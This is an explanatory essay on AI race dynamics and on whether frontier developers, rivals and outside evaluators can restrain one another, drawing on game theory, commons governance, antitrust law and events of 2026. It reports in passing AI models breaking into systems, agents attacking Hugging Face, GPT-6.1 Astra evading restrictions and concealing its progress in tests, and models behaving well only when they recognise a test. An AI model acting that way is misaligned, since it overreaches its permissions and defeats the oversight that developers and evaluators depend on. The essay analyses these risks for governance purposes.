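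If one company slows to the coordinated pace alone, the other two slow down only partly, from 50 per cent of their compute to 35. The risk falls from 75 per cent to 57, a little over a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Gan also finds that if every company raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the risk falls to 54 per cent, but the companies race faster because racing has become less dangerous, which offsets part of the benefit. For the same reason, Gan expects audits alone, like those in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, to reduce the danger without slowing the race.

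These figures illustrate how a race could work and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the companies in the model raced at the assumed speed. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. The coordinated pace is close to a halt, with each company using 0.06 per cent of its compute for capability research. A rule that delayed the finish by at most a year would leave the risk at 47 per cent.

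In Gan's model, if every company published its capability research immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace because none of them could get ahead. Gan points out that companies actually publish late and leave things out, and that their research also reaches foreign rivals. The model is about AI that escapes control, so it doesn't account for criminals, who would read the research too.

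Gan thinks a voluntary pledge to go slowly would fail, since each company would gain by speeding up. But in Gan's model, companies pick one speed and keep it, so they can never punish a rival for breaking the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

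The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as an effective rate of disaster, *λ*. The outcome changes at two values of *λ*, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, these values are 0.5 and 1.

- When *λ* is below 0.5, two firms that start level with safety earn more by racing together than by holding back together, so they have nothing to agree on.
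- Between 0.5 and 1, both would rather hold back, but each will race if it expects the other to. They are in a stag hunt, and the threat of a future race can keep them both slow.
- Above 1, racing flat out no longer makes sense even against a rival that always races, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while.

This is a counterexample to premise 4. Two selfish firms restrain each other, with no ruler and no contract, as long as the danger to themselves is big enough. But they count only their own lost profits, so they might take a risk that everyone else would find unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they cared about society's losses. For firms that don't, a law that made them pay for the harm could have a similar effect.

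In this model, the leader keeps racing if AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. If firms can hide their newest AI systems, a firm that cheats can also build a lead before its rival notices. At top speed, it gains 1 − *g* on a rival that is keeping pace with safety, so if *g* is one half, six months of secrecy gives it a three-month lead. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it.

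Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safer knowing less about each other, but their model involves a different kind of knowledge. A developer that learns a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners. If it learns instead that a rival has broken an agreement, it can respond, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. An evaluator might discourage cheating without encouraging developers to cut corners by reporting whether each company had kept to an agreed pace, but not how good its models were.

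Most of the models simplify who is racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) has the United States and China as its two main players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does distinguish a frontrunner from a laggard, who choose between racing and a moratorium. In that model, coming second safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so *W* plays much the same role as enmity does for Armstrong and colleagues. The real race has several companies inside at least two rival countries, and a deal that suits the companies may not suit their governments.

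In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played developers who chose between safe and unsafe work, and those who were behind chose unsafe work more often. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tried the game on language models, describes the rules. Safe work moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe work by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one in five chance of ending after each. Unsafe work adds to a company's risk of losing everything at the end, but that loss doesn't affect its rival's winnings. The game therefore represents a risk to one's own company more than a risk to the world. Even so, the volunteers' behaviour suggests that an agreement among developers should focus most on whoever is in last place.

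### When everyone means well

The racers in these models are self-interested, but the unilateralist's curse can lead even well-meaning developers to release a dangerous system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula. If each of *N* developers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With an error rate of 10 per cent, that chance is 41 per cent for five developers and 65 per cent for ten.

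When any developer can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one, a landowner named Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. This problem is worse when the harm is hard to judge. If an action's harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it, and four people decide separately, it is more likely than not that at least one will go ahead.

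Five developers who voted and obeyed the result would do even better than a single ruler with the same 10 per cent error rate. The vote would go wrong only if at least three of them were wrong at once, and the chance of that is about 0.9 per cent. The curse is therefore a reason for developers to decide together, and a reason for a single authority only if they won't.

Separate actors can reduce the risk that one of them acts on a mistaken judgment, even without talking to each other. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four people could each act, each should go ahead only if the action looks good by a margin about as large as their typical error. This margin corrects for the likelihood that a person who is alone in wanting to act has misjudged the action.

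Scientists have managed something like this. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The microbiologists had less money at stake than AI companies do, and no rival who might take over the world by finishing first. A vote also fails if one voter intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries voting on whether to cool the planet, one of which has already decided to do it, and they doubt that the other four should let it vote at all.

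An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without permission. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. An employee who exposes a danger at an AI company also acts unilaterally. But developers can agree to seek one another's consent before releasing a model and still leave their staff free to warn the public about it.

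### Irrigation, forests and police

In practice, people have long restrained themselves without a ruler. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying how people manage fisheries, forests and water supplies. It is hard to keep people out of such resources, and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Many economists had expected users to ruin them unless a government or private owner took charge.

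In 1961 her husband, Vincent Ostrom, and two colleagues described cities with many overlapping public bodies as polycentric, meaning that they had many centres of decision that were formally independent of one another. Such centres could still work as a system if they took account of one another, made agreements and had somewhere to settle disputes. Reformers at the time thought this arrangement was chaos and wanted to merge the bodies.

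Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the reformers' view that large, centralised police departments work better. They compared such departments in several American cities with smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, and found no case where the large department did better overall. Crime laboratories and radio services, though, worked best with only a few providers. Her colleagues also compiled records of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmer-run systems generally produced more rice, distributed water more fairly and stayed in better repair than government-run ones.

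Laboratory experiments helped to explain why. Groups of eight people who shared a resource but could not talk overused it even more than theory predicted for selfish players. Groups that could talk face to face did much better, although nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that chose their own system of penalties got 90 per cent of the best possible result. In Colombia, villagers who faced an outside rule with a one in sixteen chance of inspection took more from a simulated forest than villagers who had only talked. At those odds, the penalty in the payoff example above would have to exceed 16.

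Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements shared some broad features, which she called design principles, but she found no rules common to all of them. A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two thirds supported the principles. Frontier AI fits some of these principles better than others.

| Ostrom's design principle | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on what the resource is and who may use it | Partly. The leading developers are few and well known, but open-weight models let others in |
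| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Unclear. The same pause costs a leader and a laggard different amounts |
| Most people affected can help to change the rules | No. Almost all of them are outside the companies |
| Monitors who are users, or answer to them, watch both conduct and the resource | Weakly. Companies train models in private, and nobody can measure how much danger remains |
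| Penalties that start low and rise for repeat offenders | No. Developers have no agreed scale |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No. Developers have no common forum for this |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Uncertain. Agreements between competitors can break competition law |
| Smaller arrangements fit inside larger ones | Partly. Company, national and international bodies exist but are loosely connected |

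The companies do have some advantages that helped people in Ostrom's experiments. There are few of them, their leaders know one another's reputations and can meet in one room, and the companies expect to keep dealing with each other.

AI companies can't easily see what their rivals are doing. A farmer who takes too much water leaves a neighbour's ditch dry, and the neighbour will probably notice the same day. But Anthropic took until August 2026 to find one of its own models' January break-ins, in its own records, and its rivals had no chance of noticing.

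Small penalties work in a village because a first offence is usually small. Someone who steals a night's water can pay a fine, feel embarrassed and remain a member. A developer that secretly races ahead may do something its rivals can never undo, so a modest fine would be far too weak. Developers could still use a rising scale of penalties for lesser breaches, such as a late safety report or a refused inspection, and this might expose a cheat before it commits a serious offence.

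Villages have also had plenty of time to correct mistakes in their rules, whereas the whole dangerous period of an AI race lasts 18 months in Gan's model. No farmer sharing an irrigation system can win a permanent victory over the others, but some AI developers think the first superintelligence might settle their contest for good.

The AI industry is least able to satisfy by itself the principle that affected people should have a say in the rules. A Just Security article calls it the tragedy of AI governance that the people with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. The Nepali farmers ate the rice grown under their own rules, but if a few AI companies make the rules, most of the people who would suffer from bad ones have no part in making them. Ostrom never claimed that users could always manage alone. Many groups tried and failed, and she thought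 governments had an important role even where users did most of the work.

### Three checks and a shared blind spot

Separate bodies can also make up for one another's mistakes. Suppose a company, an outside evaluator and a government laboratory each test a new model, any of them can stop its release, and each misses 20 per cent of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three, far fewer than would get past a single good tester.

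But suppose half of each body's misses have the same cause, such as models recognising tests and behaving well in all of them. Then 10 per cent of dangerous models pass all three checks for that reason alone. Each check independently misses one in nine of the rest, so about another 0.1 per cent of all dangerous models pass all three. The total is just over 10 per cent, more than twelve times the earlier figure.

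| Checks, each missing 20% | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half the misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Four | 0.16% | 10.0% |

In the last column, a fourth check of the same kind would barely reduce failures, whereas halving the shared cause would roughly halve them. The bodies should therefore try to differ in their methods, their sources of information and who pays them. If all three rely on records the company selected, they are closer to one check than to three.

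Extra checks also stop more safe models. If each body wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe models, and does so independently, three bodies will stop 27 per cent of them. Companies will then press for fewer checks or for a right to overrule them.

A single authority could also run three different tests, so this arithmetic doesn't by itself favour dividing power. But one authority's tests would probably share a budget, a director and a theory of what to look for. Separate bodies can also miss the same problems, especially if they all use AI to search for them. Anthropic, for example, relied partly on Claude when it searched its records for more break-ins. If Claude models share a fault, a Claude reviewer might overlook it, as might every other evaluator who uses Claude for the same job.

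## Can competing AI companies hold one another back?

AI companies hire each other's staff, compete for the same customers and study each other's models within hours of release. This gives them ways to restrain a rival without authority over it. A company can publish a safety standard and leave others to explain why they haven't matched it, or promise to slow down if its rivals do too. Companies can also test one another's models or set up an industry body to write rules for all of them. These methods work only if the rival would lose something by ignoring them, such as its reputation or its best researchers.

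### The race to the top

Dario Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that competition could make AI safer. He argues that a careful company that succeeds commercially sets off a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its good practices to hire people who care about such practices. Its published risk analyses also help the public judge the whole industry.

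Amodei's best example is about hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of one of its responsible practices. When one of these candidates accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is easy to believe, because good AI researchers are scarce and losing one hurts a company immediately.

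The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the example, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice they think it values. That would mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing on capabilities as well as safety. It has the most influence when it is near the front, and it stays there by building more capable models, so its rivals copy its speed as well as its safety. Amodei admits this tension, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the method still works to some extent from behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate". If so, its rivals could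 match them all and still be unsafe.

Nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic in it, so the size of either effect is hard to measure. Hiring pressure probably works better for some practices than for others. Job candidates can easily check whether a company publishes its safety tests, but it is much harder for them to learn whether it slowed a training run when it should have. Slowing down is also a much bigger sacrifice for the company than publishing. Even good practices might speed up the race, as extra safety spending did in Gan's model.

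### Promises to pause, and their exit clauses

The history of the companies' safety frameworks gives both Amodei and Mowshowitz some support. Each framework ties a company's precautions to its danger thresholds. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below the limits they had set.

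Sixteen companies signed a pledge only eight months after one company published a voluntary policy, which is a very good example of Amodei's "race to the top." Then the companies began copying one another's exit clauses. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

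These clauses are reasonable in one respect, because a company prevents little harm by holding back a dangerous model when a rival has already released a similar one. But when every company reserves the right to act on this reasoning, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a policy that relies on its leaders' judgement. The new policy provided for a delay if they believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. In return Anthropic promised more disclosure, including regular risk reports like the one METR reviewed in October. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a report, but they could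 never have been sure that Anthropic would keep the old promise, because it was most likely to apply when the company had the most to lose by keeping it.

### The summer of 2026

Four months later, on 4 June, Anthropic offered a different kind of promise. Its research institute published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites the essay's figures that AI wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code and that a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. The institute warned that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models built their successors.

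Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It thought a real pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause, and who would decide. Goldstein points out that the essay never mentions China.

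This was a conditional commitment, a promise to show restraint if others do. It suits a stag hunt, in which each company would rather slow down if it could be sure the others would too. But if two companies each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their word forever without pausing. They need to set a date to pause together, or one has to go first. Anthropic had named no date, and it argued that stopping alone would change which company was ahead without creating the wider process that was missing.

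In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body to test frontier models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The signers said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which may be why so many senior people could sign.

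John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helped to "establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge helps in a stag hunt, because a company can hardly think it is alone in wanting to slow down after seeing its rivals' names on the same page. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

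OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for the others. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the decision to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own framework. Liu Xiaojie (2026), of the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Some of that work had resumed, but its largest planned run was still on hold. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI also moved resources into safety. It did this while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

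So a safety framework contributed to a real delay, although OpenAI was also responding to a public embarrassment. Liu quotes sceptics who asked how outsiders could tell a safety pause from a training run that had gone badly. One wondered whether laboratories would now use safety as an excuse for any disappointing result.

### Twelve days in September

By the second week of September, Sam Altman had held a staff meeting where he discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Jacob Coxon had also resigned from Anthropic. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI systems "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

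On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since roughly the summer. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

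He had thought the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense at the time. The models were then too weak to deceive or to act coherently on their own, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

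When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman agreed almost at once that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Hassabis agreed too. Their agreement got a great deal of attention, but they had committed to only a small part of what they endorsed.

| Company | What its leader endorsed | What it promised or proposed in September |
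|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slower progress across the frontier | To let in embedded evaluators, whatever rivals did |
| OpenAI | The same | To let in embedded evaluators too |
| Google | The same | To keep talking with Anthropic and OpenAI about a standards body |
| SpaceX | The same | That leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models |

None of the four companies named a maximum development speed, a maximum model size, or a date by which anything would slow. The commitment to evaluators was the easiest to check, but it had the least effect on how fast the companies could develop AI.

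On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were cheaper relatives of existing flagships and did not greatly advance the frontier. Anthropic said it had given Opus 5.5 its most rigorous alignment testing so far. The releases were therefore compatible with Amodei's call for slower progress at the frontier, which did not ask for fewer products. But the companies were also cutting prices to win business customers, and each had reason to think a customer lost during a pause might not return. Some startups that depended on their models were already nervous about talk of slowing, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

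### What had changed by December

At the end of September, OpenAI held back its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (October 2026), the model reasoned much better than its predecessor but fell short of OpenAI's thresholds for staying within its authority and for telling users plainly what it had done. In some tests it had evaded restrictions and concealed its progress. OpenAI made this costly decision about a finished product on grounds consistent with its framework and public statements.

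OpenAI did not slow the rest of its business. That same week, it introduced Dots, an agent that keeps working after its user has logged off, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched the delayed model at coding and computer use for a fifth of the price. On 1 October the Japanese investor SoftBank invested another $10 billion in the company, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion more.

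ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the company did put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead with its own initial public offering, the largest on record, on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into making later models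 more capable.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a pause by the leading company delays the frontier by no more than that company's lead, so Anthropic's pause would delay it by the full six weeks only if Anthropic is at least six weeks ahead.

The delay looks smaller beside Anthropic's recent speed. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. If all improvement stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the doubled speed, Anthropic would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 21 months at the old rate. In practice improvement would not stop, because the company can keep refining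 the models it has already pretrained. The 14-day wait is milder still, since older models can keep helping with research. Amodei presents it as a small first step.

Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on LessWrong, asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that faking a pause so publicly would be egregious and that somebody inside would expose it. A third pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The embedded evaluators could help settle the question if Anthropic lets them report on it.

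Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one doesn't fit well with the idea that shareholders make any delay impossible.

OpenAI published its own essay the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore noted that Altman runs one of the companies that could act on that concern.

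By December, both leading companies had accepted delays of weeks or a few months. Each had acted alone, based on its assessment of its own models. They had not agreed on a shared limit, which a coordinated slowdown would need.

### When an agreement to pause is illegal

AI companies that agree to a shared limit could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But courts condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. An agreement to stop developing and selling AI models for a while might count as one of these.

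Felstead, a specialist in competition law, compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Chance of holding rivals back |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Poor, because rivals can carry on |
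| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still halts another's work | Better, if all of them sign |
| The companies agree with one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal whatever the purpose | Good, if they can verify it and punish cheating |
| A law requires every company to pause | Very low | Good, if the government enforces it |

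The features that would make a private pause work would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties for cheating all show that competitors have agreed on when to bring products to market.

A court might not accept safety as an excuse even if it applied the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that bidding against one another on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But the companies' lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, in which customers can claim three times their losses.

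Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can discuss safety. A waiver might cover only the discussions, or it might also cover any resulting limit on training. Federal officials could state in guidance that they would judge monitored safety pauses by the rule of reason. That would help, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Congress could give fuller protection, similar to the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-approved plan to meet a national need. The government used this provision for medical supplies during the covid pandemic.

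None of this would protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Its only comparable guidance for standards that competitors agree on covers environmental and social sustainability.

Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about the measures a company can take alone, which include all the delays of 2026. A company can admit evaluators, hold back a model or publish its test results without a competitor's agreement. Amodei is right that a common speed limit is different. The companies could make a fair amount of progress without an exemption, but they have a credible legal reason not to agree on a limit that would slow all frontier development.

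Companies could also misuse a waiver. During a price war, an agreement to release fewer models could be worth billions of dollars to them, even if none of them cared about safety. Felstead therefore wants narrow conditions that would keep companies from using a safety agreement to hide ordinary collusion. A waiver would make an agreement lawful, but if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would still do better by breaking it.

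### Rivals as inspectors

Companies take much less legal risk by sharing information and testing one another's models than by agreeing to slow down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop common safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The forum gives members a place to talk, but it does not license their models or punish them.

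In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company learned something that its rival might not have chosen to publicize. But the models were already on sale, so the tests came too late to affect the decision to release them.

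Musk's proposal would have such tests done before release. Hassabis's would have a permanent body run them, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). FINRA is a demanding model. It writes rules for brokers, examines their books, fines them and can expel them from the business. The law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to be members. FINRA also answers to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body that companies could join or leave as they pleased would have little in common with FINRA.

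Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Someone also has to set measurement standards, tell the right people when a test is failed and make the company fix the fault.

The American nuclear industry has an organisation that does much of this, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at a similar reactor in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The operators there caught it in time, but the lesson had not reached Pennsylvania. The power companies founded INPO in December 1979.

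INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some members are on loan from other power companies, so they know from their own jobs what a well-run control room looks like. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly rated plant has to sit among colleagues who know the rating. The industry's insurer also requires INPO membership and charges companies with poor ratings more.

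Serious trouble at American plants became much less common. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. Tighter government rules after the accident and more experienced operators account for some of the improvement, but the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely, thought the institute had made a large difference. He called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another meltdown at anyone's plant could finish the whole industry. Federal law reinforced that belief by making every reactor owner help pay for a serious accident at any reactor.

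Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made few real changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board of directors, and its two top executives soon left. The letter had force because the plant was already closed and the company needed the regulator's permission to reopen.

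AI companies are to some extent exposed to one another's mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's agents, but it brought scrutiny to the whole industry, and Amodei told every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. The companies could also use a system for sharing near misses. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at an Ohio nuclear plant, but operators at Three Mile Island weren't warned before the same thing happened there in 1979. The security tests that went wrong at more than one AI company in 2026 are an obvious parallel. An insurer that charged more for careless training might also influence companies that ignore open letters.

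Power companies had a big advantage over AI companies, however, because in 1979 most of them were local monopolies that sold electricity in separate territories, and their regulators often let them recover the cost of safety improvements from customers. An engineer from Ohio could tour a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would help take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see training methods worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic would be foolish to allow it. An AI version of INPO would probably have to get its inspectors from outside its member companies.

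## Can outside evaluators check the companies?

Outside evaluators have tested AI models for years, and some now work inside the companies that build them. They add knowledge but not control, because they cannot order a company to stop. A good evaluator could tell the imaginary ruler which adviser to believe, which he had no way of knowing even though he could shut any data centre.

To check a company, an outside evaluator needs access to whatever the check depends on, which may be a model, the records of its training or the people who trained it. It needs to know where to look and how a test can mislead. It has to be independent enough to lose nothing by reporting bad news, and free to publish that news. Someone also has to be obliged to act on the findings, because otherwise the company can ignore them.

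These requirements often conflict. People who know enough to inspect a frontier developer have often worked for one or have friends who do. The more secrets a company shows an evaluator, the more say it will want over what the evaluator publishes.

### From scope to publication

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows how an assessment works when the company cooperates. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

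METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

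METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the old rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At 1.3, Anthropic makes about 16 months of progress at the old rate in a year, and at 3 it makes three years' worth. A government that planned for the first could be badly unprepared for the second. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that figure too.

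Readers still learned how close Anthropic's estimate was to a twofold speed-up, which the company had not made clear. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

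Before publication, Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. METR had kept the right to say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is hidden.

METR had no power to make anyone respond. It thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold, but Anthropic decides what that threshold means and what to do if a model crosses it.

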